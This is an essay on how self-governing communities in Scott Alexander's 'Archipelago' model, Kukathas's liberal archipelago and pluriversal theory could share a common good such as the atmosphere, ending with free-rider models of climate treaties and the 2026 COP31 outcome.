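*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, published on the forum LessWrong, attacks Alexander's design. Alexander lets every island write a charter and choose its own government, from absolute monarchy to direct democracy, but he describes no charter for UniGov. The critic asks who would volunteer for the army and who would control it, and can only presume that UniGov's legitimacy comes from that control. Alexander also doesn't say who would pick the teachers or write the curriculum. The members love paying taxes to a government in which they have no say, which the critic calls taxation without representation. Alexander does introduce these patriotic taxpayers with the words "In my fantasy".

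Some of the critic's other objections are weaker. The critic predicts that communities would keep splitting until each had only one or two members, because people would rather found a new island than accept a punishment. Alexander observes that Americans hardly ever move for political reasons, which makes this unlikely. Islands would also still settle how their members work, worship and marry, so the critic exaggerates in concluding that they are largely irrelevant and that the government decides everything. That conclusion is fair for spillovers, however.

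Several commenters replied that a model need not be a blueprint. One wrote that nobody rejects a theory of the atomic nucleus because it is bad at describing how electricity flows through wires. Another said the post helps readers judge real decisions, such as whether California or Texas should secede, by asking whether they would bring the world closer to the Archipelago. The critic answered that people would be right to make training compulsory for every dog in a world where all dogs were seven feet tall, but that we can't conclude anything about our own world from this.

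The commenters are right about Alexander's intentions, since he says the Archipelago doesn't look like a practical solution. Their example of secession shows how the model can mislead people who use it as a guide. An independent Texas would be a new island, but no UniGov would govern both it and the states it had left. The federal laws and courts that now bind both sides of the border would no longer apply in Texas. Judging by the rivers in Brazil, the water that flows out of Texas would probably get dirtier. Creating islands is much easier than creating an authority above them, so a world that moves towards the Archipelago one secession at a time may never get a central authority.

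### Kukathas's archipelago without a ruler

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, whose *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) appeared eleven years before Alexander's post, would not want a central authority. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) explains that in his version, a liberal society is the sea, and the islands are associations that make their own rules. The associations may be as illiberal as they please, because freedom to associate and freedom to leave are enough to make the whole society liberal. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, describes "competing and overlapping jurisdictions" in place of a hierarchy.

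In *Plato and Hobbes*, a Big Think talk, Kukathas explains that he chose the archipelago metaphor to replace two older ones. Plato compared society to a ship whose passengers must trust a navigator, and Hobbes compared it to a single body made up of all its citizens. Both describe a closed society, but real borders keep shifting. By Kukathas's count, Europe had about 700 principalities five hundred years ago, 20 states in 1900 and some 55 today. He prefers toleration, which lets people go on disagreeing, to a justice that settles what is right and then enforces it. One of his examples is a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan, who has a family, a skill and a religion he has never thought to question. UniGov would have sent a teacher to his school, but Kukathas sees no need to challenge the man's beliefs.

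Norton largely sympathises, but he wants everyone to have an education and another way to make a living, so that leaving is a real option, and he wants the state to step in when parents refuse medical care for a child. Without these safeguards, he fears a "mosaic of tyrannies", the phrase Kukathas uses when quoting this objection.

In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas argues that any state that sets out to be only an umpire comes under pressure to put more substance into its rulings. He agrees with Tocqueville that majorities tend to centralise and standardise, and adds that the powerful do so too. In *E pluribus plurum* (2012), he applies this argument to Nozick's minimal state. According to a summary by Mark Friedman in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, Kukathas points out that the minimal state must collect taxes, which could choke off communities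 that produce little surplus, and must decide how easy leaving should be. It will therefore "never be merely a framework". Friedman replies that Nozick needed only to show that people who respect each other's rights could arrive at a minimal state by voluntary steps, and that how real states behave is a separate question. That may save Nozick's theory, but a community harmed by its neighbour's smoke needs an authority that works in practice, so Kukathas's doubts about real states matter. So does Friedman's remark that he knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy protects people's rights.

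In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), Kukathas compares two imaginary societies. The communities in the Federation of Liberty agree only to leave each other alone, so some of them may keep slaves. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' freedom, which requires a central judicial body to define freedom. He thinks the most powerful communities would more than likely capture that body. He reluctantly chooses the Federation because he believes nobody should be a final court of appeal.

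The Federation's members may use force only against those who start or threaten physical violence against them or their property, so their options against smoke depend on whether it counts as violence. If it doesn't, the people downwind can only try persuasion. If it does, they may defend themselves, and since no court stands above them, they judge their own case. A strong island could then destroy a weak one's power station in self-defence, but a weak island would have no such remedy against a strong one. If the pollutant were a gas that mixes worldwide, every island would have grounds to attack every other. The libertarian writer J. C. Lester complains that Kukathas has no coherent account of aggression, which Kukathas would need to settle whether pollution counts.

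The overlapping jurisdictions are more promising. Islands could form one body for a river and another for a fishing ground, with neither above the other. This may be enough for a problem like the ring of dikes, where a community that neglects its share floods itself along with everyone else, but it is not enough for the atmosphere, because an island that stays out still benefits from what the members do and nobody can make it join. Kukathas mentions climate change in his talk, but only as one of the forces that make islands appear and disappear.

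### How bad would capture have to be?

In the example of twenty equal communities that share one sky, even a captured authority is better for every community than none. Each has a net gain of 19.5 when all act alone and 200 when all supply 20 units of protection. If eleven of them captured the authority, they could supply 11 units each, which is best for them as a group, and order the other nine to supply 20 each. Each of the eleven would then gain 240.5, and each of the nine would gain 101. The nine would have good reason to be angry, but they would still gain about five times as much as with no authority.

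The eleven have no reason to stop there, since they give up nothing for each further unit the nine supply. If they demand 26 units, the nine are worse off than with no authority, and at 30 units each of the nine loses 59. Whether Kukathas is right to prefer no authority therefore depends on what restrains the majority. Free movement restrains it a little, because residents of the nine can move to any favoured island that will take them, though only the capital has to let them in. A rule that every island must supply the same amount would restrain it much more, because the eleven would have to supply it too and would then choose 20, the best amount for everyone. But where communities differ, as Easton and Weston did, a single rule is also wasteful.

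### The case for a narrow mandate

Another possible safeguard is to keep the authority's list of tasks short. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 Substack essay, argues that the more urgent a problem is, the narrower the mandate should be. It uses UniGov as an example, but describes UniGov's only task as protecting the right to leave, omitting the rest of Alexander's list. Its main real example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and helps countries develop nuclear power. The essayist thinks that smaller countries accept the agency's rules because it keeps to nuclear matters, and that if activists used it to promote feminism in Iran, its credibility would collapse and Iran would end up with nuclear weapons.

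The calculation above partly supports this. A majority that controls only the rules on smoke cannot use them to take over its neighbours' schools. But it can still demand 30 units, because a narrow mandate doesn't limit how much the authority may demand within it.

The essay's other example, the American federal government, raises a further difficulty. According to the essay, that government began with shared defence and economic integration as its main priorities, and the Tenth Amendment limited it to the powers listed in the Constitution, but Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression as a pretext to go far beyond them. If so, a crisis was enough to overturn a narrow written mandate. An authority whose whole purpose is to handle urgent dangers will have many crises it could use as pretexts.

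A short mandate can also give an authority wide influence. Nuclear weapons require special materials that countries can produce in only a few kinds of plant, so inspectors can concentrate on those and ignore nearly everything else. Carbon dioxide comes from heating, steel, cement, transport and cleared forest, so an authority that only limited these emissions would still have some influence over how every island lives. The essayist also admits that powerful countries can ignore the nuclear agency. They may tolerate it partly for that reason, but a climate authority that the largest emitters could ignore would achieve very little.

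The narrowest workable authority might cap the Archipelago's total emissions, give each island a share, and let the islanders decide how to stay within it. One island could then give up cars and another beef. UniGov would have no reason to interfere in those choices, but it would still have to set the total, divide it up, check the figures and act against islands that cheat. The division would probably cause the bitterest disputes, and in Alexander's story the islands have no vote on how it is done. Equal shares for each island favour the small ones, equal shares for each person favour the crowded ones, and shares based on past emissions reward the islands that polluted most.

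## The pluriverse's agreements without a common ruler

Before UniGov can give each island its share of emissions, somebody has to decide what the islands are sharing and who shares it. Kukathas distrusts a central authority because powerful communities would capture it. Writers on the pluriverse object to the earlier assumption that one description of what is shared could serve everybody. They would rather the parties make agreements with each other and keep renewing them, with each party keeping its own understanding of what is shared.

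### Whose river?

*The Uncommons* (Blaser and de la Cadena, 2017) starts with South American governments, both conservative and progressive, that depend on exporting raw materials. They dam rivers, strip-mine mountains and clear land for plantations. When this means taking land and water that local people hold in common, they justify it as serving the common good of the nation. The claim has some basis, since the progressive governments tend to spend the revenue on reducing poverty. Opponents of a dam answer that the river is a commons and should stay with the people who live by it.

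Blaser and de la Cadena noticed that the two sides agree on a lot, since both treat the river as a resource and argue about which humans should have it. People they had met in these conflicts gave a further reason for resisting. These people felt obliged to forests, rivers and mountains, which they described as powerful persons, and feared what might follow if they failed in those obligations.

*Uncommons*, de la Cadena's short keyword entry for the Society for Cultural Anthropology, discusses Ausangate, an Andean mountain that is also what she calls an earth-being. A state can recognise a "sacred mountain", because that phrase only describes what some people believe, but the state has no way to recognise Ausangate itself as somebody with a stake. Environmentalists may not manage this either. De la Cadena compares their alliance with villagers to that of an orchid and a wasp, which come together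 for different reasons. She takes this idea from the Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who calls it divergence.

Many writers on the commons rely on the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that a decision belongs to the smallest unit able to handle it and moves up to a larger one only when the smaller units would come into conflict. In this picture, villages are nested inside regions, regions inside countries, and countries inside the world. Casper Bruun Jensen, whose article Blaser and de la Cadena introduce, tested this picture on the Mekong. Villages on its banks see the river as a source of food and income, governments along its course see a source of electricity, and international conservationists see a store of biodiversity.

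Jensen argues that each of these three rivers is a project that people have to maintain, and that it becomes large or small through its links to other projects, not by fitting inside a larger river or containing a smaller one. Conservationists who want to protect the river's fish may need to pay for forestry or tourism so that the villagers fish less. Villagers may welcome the forestry because it keeps out loggers and plantations, or because they can spend some of its money on offerings to spirits. The national charity that runs it wants to improve their incomes. The village forest is now part of "global biodiversity", and the village has allies abroad, though the partners still want different things.

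The criticism also applies to Oates's idea of matching each shared good with a government that covers exactly the people the good reaches. The Mekong's fish reach the villages, its electricity reaches a country, and its biodiversity arguably reaches everyone. Whoever draws the boundary therefore partly decides which of these uses takes priority. A state that says a dam dispute must move up to the national level, for example, has already put electricity first.

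But some effects reach people regardless of anybody's project. A dam holds back water from villages downstream whether or not they have joined a conservation scheme, and the sewage in Brazil's rivers flowed across the new county borders. Measurement can show which people a decision affects, even if it can't show what each of them stands to lose.

### Agreeing without meaning the same thing

Blaser and de la Cadena use equivocation to explain how parties can cooperate without agreeing on what they share. Equivocation occurs when people use the same word for different things without noticing. The term comes from the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro.

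In the nineteenth century King Mongkut of Siam predicted a total solar eclipse and led an expedition into the jungle to watch it. His guests included court astrologers, French astronomers, diplomats and the governor of Singapore. Scientists later remembered the trip as a victory of modern science over superstition, while Thai astrologers remembered it as the beginning of modern Thai astrology. Both groups could congratulate the king without having to persuade each other.

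Sometimes people deliberately leave an equivocation unresolved. When Indonesia's National Museum sent heirloom daggers to Bali for a state commemoration, its staff regarded them as fragile objects, while the Balinese treated them as beings with power. A priest picked them up without gloves, and a Muslim member of the museum's staff worried about drinking the holy water. After that, the ritual handlers stopped touching the daggers with bare hands, and somebody assured the staff member that God had removed the bacteria.

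Blaser and de la Cadena point out that the two sides did not make equal concessions for this peace. The Balinese changed their ritual to suit the museum. In Siam astrology became "modern", while science had its own view confirmed. The stronger party can come to believe that there was only ever one way of seeing the matter, so Blaser and de la Cadena recommend "controlled equivocation", in which people keep their differences in sight while they work together. Their example is a digital archive that anthropologists and software developers built with a Māori group for its ancestral treasures, or *taonga*. The developers began by treating each treasure as something like a person. This caused trouble until they understood that, for the Māori participants, relationships come first and make a thing *taonga*. They then redesigned the database around relationships.

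Equivocation works best when one action satisfies everybody. A village that owes a duty to its forest and a charity that counts species can agree to leave the trees standing. Equivocation helps much less when the parties must agree on an amount. The three islands that wanted different concentrations of carbon dioxide understood one another, and no ambiguity about the word "atmosphere" would satisfy all three.

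### Slowing the decision down

Stengers and the French sociologist Bruno Latour developed a theory of such negotiations, which they call cosmopolitics. Blaser's *Is Another Cosmopolitics Possible?* (2016) contrasts it with "reasonable politics", which assumes that everyone has a different view of a single reality. Suppose officials want to close a hunt because a herd is shrinking, and the hunters reply that the animals will leave if people stop treating them properly. In reasonable politics, the officials can treat the reply as a cultural belief and carry on with their count. Under cosmopolitics, nobody may dismiss the reply as unreal at the outset, because the parties do not start with a common world, though they might reach one by negotiating. Stengers wants decisions to slow down when some of those affected cannot explain what they stand to lose in terms the others accept.

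Blaser thinks this still leans too far towards a common world. In his study of a conflict over caribou in Labrador, he asks who gets to take part in composing such a world, and concludes that cosmopolitics might have a different aim.

Delay harms different people in different disputes. When the parties are arguing about a dam, delay protects the villagers because the river keeps flowing, but in a dispute about carbon it protects the polluter, who can keep burning coal.

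### The Dish With One Spoon

Escobar mainly argues that commons exist within worlds. People maintain a shared pasture or fishery as part of a whole way of life, so a commons is hard to move elsewhere and hard to destroy. When ranchers on Colombia's Caribbean coast put up barbed wire in the early twentieth century, the fences blocked the movement of people and animals, but the inhabitants kept trying to rebuild their commons. Escobar says less about how two such worlds should share one territory. Two groups of nations around the Great Lakes of North America had an agreement for doing this.

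In *Looking after Gdoo-naaganinaa*, Simpson (2008) describes a treaty between the Anishinaabe (or Nishnaabeg), who include the Ojibwe, Odawa, Potawatomi and Mississauga peoples, and the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy that began with five nations. She describes it from the Anishinaabe side, drawing on elders' teachings and written history. *Gdoo-naaganinaa* means "our dish". The language has two words for "our", and this one includes the person addressed. The dish was the hunting territory that the Anishinaabe and Haudenosaunee shared in what is now southern Ontario. The Haudenosaunee call the treaty the Dish With One Spoon and say that nobody may bring a knife to the dish, in case someone gets hurt.

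Both peoples had to look after the dish and not abuse it. Anishinaabe hunters were to take only what they needed, share it and waste no part of the animal, and their leaders had to consider the next seven generations as well as the plants and animals. The Haudenosaunee followed their own rules about land. Each kept its own government, and neither gained a right to settle the other's land or absorb its people. No joint council had power over both. They maintained the treaty by meeting regularly and repeating its ceremonies.

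Simpson presents treaties among peoples as part of a wider practice that also includes animals. In a story she takes from the legal scholar John Borrows, the deer, moose and caribou leave Anishinaabe country because people have been wasting their meat. They return after the hunters promise to respect the animals' bodies, preserve their fields and forests, and leave tobacco where they kill. In this story, the hunters have a reason for restraint that does not depend on what their neighbours do.

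*Naagan ge bezhig emkwaan* (Jacobs and Lytwyn 2020) traces the treaty's history through colonial records. Anishinaabe and Haudenosaunee warriors fought over the region in the seventeenth century, and the nations renewed the Dish at a great peace council in Montreal in 1701. Jacobs and Lytwyn credit the treaty with preventing war between the nations ever since. That is good evidence that it worked as a peace treaty. The evidence that it conserved game is weaker, because Simpson describes what hunters ought to do and neither work includes animal counts.

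The two sides read the treaty somewhat differently. At a council in 1840, the Onondaga chief John Buck said his people's wampum belt, a woven record in shell beads, meant that the two peoples should have all the game in common. The Anishinaabe chief Yellowhead answered that the Ojibwe held the hunting right north of Lake Ontario, and that the Haudenosaunee could hunt there only when they came to smoke the pipe of peace. Jacobs and Lytwyn side with Yellowhead and hold that the Dish always meant sharing by permission. Peace lasted despite the difference, much as Blaser and de la Cadena would expect.

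A difference in interpretation with the British was ruinous. In 1790 Chief Egoucheway agreed at Detroit to give a large tract to King George III. Four years later he complained that settlers had asked for room to build a house and plant a garden, then fenced in large tracts. Egoucheway seems to have had the Dish in mind, while British officials believed they had bought the land. The British had the power to act on their interpretation, and they took control of the territory over the next decades. Simpson writes that the Anishinaabe had expected the newcomers to take care of the dish too.

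### Why two can share what twenty cannot

Even among willing parties, an agreement like the Dish becomes harder to keep as more of them join. In the earlier model, each unit of protection is worth 1 to every community, and a hunter's restraint can count as protection. If two communities cooperate, each supplies 2 units and gains a net 2 a year. If one drops back to a single unit, it gains 2.5 that year, but its neighbour, left without a partner, then drops back too, and each gains only 1.5 a year. Compared with cooperating, the cheater gains 0.5 in the first year but loses 0.5 in each later year.

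If one of twenty communities leaves the agreement, the other nineteen still do best by cooperating with each other. Each of them supplies 19 units, and the one that left has a net gain of 361.5 a year, against 200 if it had stayed. The nineteen could threaten to abandon the agreement, but this would cut their own gain from 181.5 to 19.5 each, so the threat is hard to believe. In this model, a community does better by leaving whenever the agreement has four or more parties.

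Ceremony and kinship make people less willing to leave, an effect the model ignores. Both also take time and depend on people meeting. Mississauga fish clans gathered twice a year at a narrows north of present-day Toronto to renew their relations with the fish. Such close relations would be hard to maintain among nearly two hundred states.

Extending the Dish to everyone has caused a different problem. From 2014, universities and public bodies in Ontario mentioned it in the statements they read out before events, and Ryerson University's version said that all newcomers had been invited into the treaty. Jacobs and Lytwyn object that this blurs the right of particular First Nations to decide who may use their land. Hayden King, an Anishinaabe writer who helped draft Ryerson's statement, came to regret it and said that treaties are real institutions, not metaphors. Treating the Dish as a general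 invitation gives strangers a claim on the hosts, whereas the original agreement was between known parties who had claims on each other.

### One planet and no single "we"

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty accepts much of the pluriversal picture of politics but doubts that it can deal with the climate. *Planetary Politics and the Climates of History* (Mann, 2025) follows his argument through two books. Chakrabarty noticed that "globe" means different things in "globalisation" and "global warming". In globalisation it refers to a human story of empires, trade and many peoples, while in global warming it refers to a planet whose living and non-living processes made human life possible long before politics existed. Scientists study this planet as a single system.

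In *The Climate of History in a Planetary Age* (2021), Chakrabarty hoped for a new kind of politics that would extend justice to the non-human world. By *One Planet, Many Worlds* (2023), he had given up this hope. He now thinks politics begins from human experience and therefore from disagreement, and that it "assumes humanity to be a pluriverse". There is no single "we" to respond to the one planet people share.

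The pluriverse's advocates face the problem that a hundred agreements may each be fair and faithfully kept while the emissions they allow still add up to a dangerous total. The effect on the atmosphere depends only on that total, but nobody who makes an agreement about a forest or a river is responsible for it.

Blaser and de la Cadena have a possible reply, since they regard the single world itself as something people make. They write that global biodiversity is a plausible idea only as long as people successfully link its many local versions, just as a railway system exists only while its stations, tracks and signals connect. This is a fair account of conservation programmes, and it would also fit a temperature target, which somebody has to propose and others have to adopt. It does not fit carbon dioxide itself, which spreads from a power station around the planet whether or not anyone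 has connected the places it reaches.

Mann replies differently. He sees no reason to regret that politics is merely human, and he denies that geological time is just a much longer version of historical time. People have to make political decisions before the planet's history can mean anything to them, and only people, "or some portion of us", will decide what to do. He may well be right about history, but this doesn't make separate decisions combine into a joint response. Chakrabarty doesn't offer a framework for addressing the crisis either, as Wennerström notes in a review of the second book. He says politics must find solidarities across differences, or suspend the differences for a while, and he wonders how long "a while" is.

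### Progress in reverse

Masaki complains that pluriversal writers reverse the modern idea of progress. He argues that projects for a pluriverse are already bound up with the state and capitalism, and that the projects and these institutions can "cross-fertilise each other for a common cause". Writers who see modern institutions as something to leave behind will tend to overlook such combinations or treat them as contamination.

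Escobar is open to this charge. He lists carbon markets alongside land grabbing as attacks on the commons, without asking whether a carbon market might ever protect a forest community. Yet he also finds allies in European movements over energy and local food, and the Yurumanguí communities hold their land under a collective title that Colombian law recognises. Blaser and de la Cadena are less open to it, because their examples are full of mixtures, such as the villagers who feed their spirits with a conservation project's money. They also insist that such practices keep changing and are not relics of an untouched past. The pluriverse can drop the idea of a single direction without losing much. Masaki leaves open how weaker communities can use state and market institutions without having to give way each time, as the Balinese did over the daggers.

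### Small politics and large totals

Other critics think the pluriverse is too local to matter. Blaser (2022), in *Sobre o Antropoceno propriamente político*, the Portuguese version of a 2019 article, answers the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the geographer Erik Swyngedouw. Žižek and Swyngedouw argue that the existing order easily absorbs local environmental struggles by treating them as interests to negotiate or dismissing them as irrational. For them, a demand is truly political only if the order cannot meet it without changing its foundations. Swyngedouw's model is Rosa Parks, who sat in the "wrong" seat on a segregated bus and began a protest that others carried much further.

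Blaser replies that observers can identify such a moment only afterwards, because the existing order shapes what they can notice. In 1955 many people would have seen only a quarrel about a seat, so nobody can rule out a local struggle in advance. He also distinguishes "liberal" openness, which admits newcomers to politics once they have described themselves in familiar terms, from "radical" openness, which requires the hosts to put their own terms at risk.

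In *For Emplacement*, Blaser (2024) argues that solutions to the great crises should come out of particular places, and that more globalisation, technology and extraction only make the crises worse. The book draws on his work with the Yshiro in South America and the Innu in Canada. The geographer Bruce Braun, one of its reviewers, describes its approach as a "small" politics that would build connected but different collectives.

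The free-riding model leaves out an advantage of this programme. A community that protects a forest out of duty to it has no reason to do less when others cheat. If one of the twenty communities supplied the full 20 units out of such a duty and the rest still supplied one each, the total would rise from 20 to 39. Getting close to the best total of 400 would require most of the others to act on a similar duty. A mining company kept out of one valley may also open a mine in another.

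Advocates hope that alliances will make up for the lack of a common ruler. Escobar counts peasant networks such as La Vía Campesina, the European degrowth movement and the Andean idea of *buen vivir*, or living well, as part of a wider transition. Such movements can spread arguments and support from one place to another, and when they stop mines and plantations, they protect more than their own land. But they can unite against a mine more easily than they can agree on how much each member may emit. An alliance that set and enforced such limits would be on the way to becoming an authority.

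### When one side refuses to negotiate

All these proposals need parties who are willing to talk. Latour's best-known scheme was a "parliament of things", in which representatives would speak for rivers and animals as well as people. According to the political theorist Wendy Brown, he later concluded that climate change and the fear it causes had destroyed the common ground this parliament depended on.

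Blaser and de la Cadena include a case in which negotiation never starts. In 1965 and 1966, anti-communist paramilitaries and their helpers killed between 80,000 and 150,000 people on Bali and buried many of the bodies on beaches. Investors, including some who had promoted the massacres, later built hotels there. Today the dead demand cremation by possessing the living and appearing to them, and satisfying them fully would require removing the hotels. But many Balinese live off tourism, and the anthropologist Margaret Wiener, who studied the dispute, expects tourism to win. In a footnote, Blaser and de la Cadena wonder whether the industry might respond if the hauntings became frequent enough to be bad publicity.

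The footnote amounts to an admission that the hotels will negotiate when refusing would hurt them. Pluriversal movements do apply this kind of pressure. In La Toma, in south-western Colombia, an Afrodescendant community has resisted gold mining since 2008, and Escobar quotes one activist as saying, "I might get killed here but I am not leaving". A community can put pressure on a mining company that needs its land, but not on the owners of a power station on another continent, who can ignore the community and still change its weather.

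## The atmosphere

Carbon dioxide from a power station mixes through the atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne released in Texas warms the Marshall Islands as much as a tonne released there. Cuts in emissions are therefore the clearest case of a summation good. In 2025 the American government asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to remove US data from its annual report on emissions. Inger Andersen, UNEP's head, called this "obviously impossible" because there is only one planet, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

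No community can have its own climate. UN experts expect the sea to rise five to ten centimetres by 2050, which would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5°C warming target, UN declares*. Islanders there can build sea walls, but the water would rise by almost exactly the same amount even if they stopped burning fuel altogether.

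### Why a climate treaty loses its members

Countries have no UniGov above them, so a climate treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that such self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. In his model, a treaty attracts many members only if cooperating would achieve little more than acting separately.

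A simplified version with yes-or-no choices shows why. Suppose each of twenty countries decides whether to close its coal plants. Each closure is worth 1 to every country, including the one that closes, and costs that country 2.5. If all twenty close, each gains 17.5 after costs. A country that leaves the treaty and keeps its plants gets 19, because the other nineteen still gain 16.5 each by carrying on. Countries keep gaining by leaving until only three members remain, with a gain of 0.5 each. If one of these left, the other two would lose by carrying on, so they would keep their plants too and the leaver would get nothing. The treaty therefore holds at three members, and the world gains 52.5 out of a possible 350.

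Now suppose that a closure costs 18.5. Cooperation among all twenty would gain each only 1.5, yet a treaty of nineteen holds, because eighteen would lose by continuing and each member knows that the treaty would end if it left. The world gains 28.5 out of a possible 30. A member stays only if the treaty would collapse without it, which happens when the members' benefits barely exceed their costs.

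In Barrett's second model, the other countries can punish a country that abandons the agreement by suspending their own cuts in later years, but only if they would not prefer to call off the punishment. Neither nineteen countries nor nineteen communities could make that threat believable, so the second model leads to the same gloomy conclusion as the first.

### Tariffs in place of an army

In *Climate Clubs*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a flat tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He wanted a penalty that members would be willing to impose. In his simulations, groups without penalties were stable only if they cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties could hold a large group together.

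In the example with cheap closures, a country that stays out saves 1.5, since it avoids a cost of 2.5 but gives up the benefit of 1 that its own closure would bring it. Suppose that each club member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.15. Three members can impose a cost of only 0.45, so nobody joins them. Eleven can impose 1.65, so a twelfth country joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the rest, and soon all twenty are in. The club can therefore work without a world government if it starts with eleven members. Tariffs are much less effective when closures are expensive. If a closure costs 18.5, staying out saves 17.5, and each member's tariffs would have to cost an outsider about six times as much to keep everybody in.

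Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepted that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate, linked agreements on particular gases and industries.

The dispute about legitimacy has already begun. The European Union and Britain are introducing charges on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. These are milder than Nordhaus's tariff, which would fall on all of an outsider's goods. Governments at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, still argued over such charges as "unilateral trade measures", according to ECIU's *COP30*. The conference ended by launching a three-year dialogue on trade, according to the American policy group C2ES (2026).

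A club would let Alexander's islands enforce a carbon limit without sending UniGov's soldiers to the coal island. But its power would depend on the size of its members' markets. A rich island could seriously damage the coal island's exports, while the low-lying island that could be submerged may buy too little for its tariffs to matter. The founders would also choose the carbon price, and everyone else would have to accept it or pay the tariffs. Writers on the pluriverse would add that a single price treats emissions from a villager's cooking fire and a holiday flight as equivalent, which is the kind of common description they object to.

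### The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Governments have already written trade penalties into one successful environmental treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Members banned trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. In 1990 the rich members also agreed to pay the extra costs that poorer members faced in complying. Every UN member state has joined.

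The trade ban was only part of the reason. American officials had calculated that preventing skin cancer would justify giving up CFCs even if no other country did so, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. In the twenty-country example, this is like the United States paying less than 1 to act and gaining 1 from its own action. The trade ban and the payments then drew in countries for which the balance of costs and benefits was less favourable. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace because people use them for heating, transport, steel and most of the world's electricity.

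Governments first tried to control greenhouse gases with fixed limits. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, high-income countries agreed to cut their emissions to 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*. The treaty had no trade penalties, the United States never ratified it, and Canada later left. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C, but no fixed limits. Countries decide for themselves what to do, and each new pledge has to go beyond the last, according to The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026). Nordhaus argued in Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020) that both treaties invite free-riding because they rely on voluntary arrangements.

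The Paris Agreement is probably the closest that nearly two hundred governments have come to what pluriversal writers recommend. Each party describes its contribution in its own way, no council can overrule it, and all return every five years to renew their promises, a little like the nations that shared the Dish With One Spoon. One large difference is that the parties are states, which make promises about forests and rivers on behalf of people who may not recognise the state's description of those places.

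### What the pledges add up to

The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). In October 2026 UNEP concluded that countries had lost the chance to stay within about 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that follows governments' climate policies, published its own projections in November, which appear in Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026). The two sets are close:

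| If governments... | UNEP: warming by 2100 | Climate Action Tracker: warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| continue their current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| also keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

Even on the lowest path that UNEP considers, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. To follow it, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges amount to 11 to 15 per cent. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether this is possible.

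The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, according to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase among countries whose emissions rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

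Other countries have not followed it out of the treaty, and by August 2026 new pledges covered 154 parties. Barrett's model suggests that countries stay because membership is little burden when each country chooses its own pledge. The pledges are modest. The International Energy Agency found that the new round implies no faster yearly cuts than the previous one.

Progress has come more from falling costs than from the treaty's demands. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* (2026) reports that clean electricity met all the growth in world demand for power in 2025. It also reports that researchers expect carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because of solar and wind power and partly because of the war with Iran. Better solar panels, like vaccines, are close to a best-shot good, because a cheaper panel lowers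 the cost of closing a coal plant everywhere. Once closing a plant costs a country less than the closure is worth to it, the country needs neither a treaty nor a tariff to persuade it.

### No agreement in Antalya

The next conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. The final draft acknowledged that temperatures would pass 1.5°C and gave prominence to carbon capture, but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those who objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). But Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (2026) reports that, according to sources in the conference's presidency, Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the European Union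 then raised objections about trade. Negotiations on cutting emissions also failed after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to an Indian think tank's account in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

Delegates did adopt 46 narrower decisions, on matters such as carbon markets and adaptation funds (Daily Sabah, *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, 2026). But these conferences work by consensus, so a handful of governments can block a text. This veto does little for the Marshall Islands, because deadlock, like delay, lets everyone else keep emitting.

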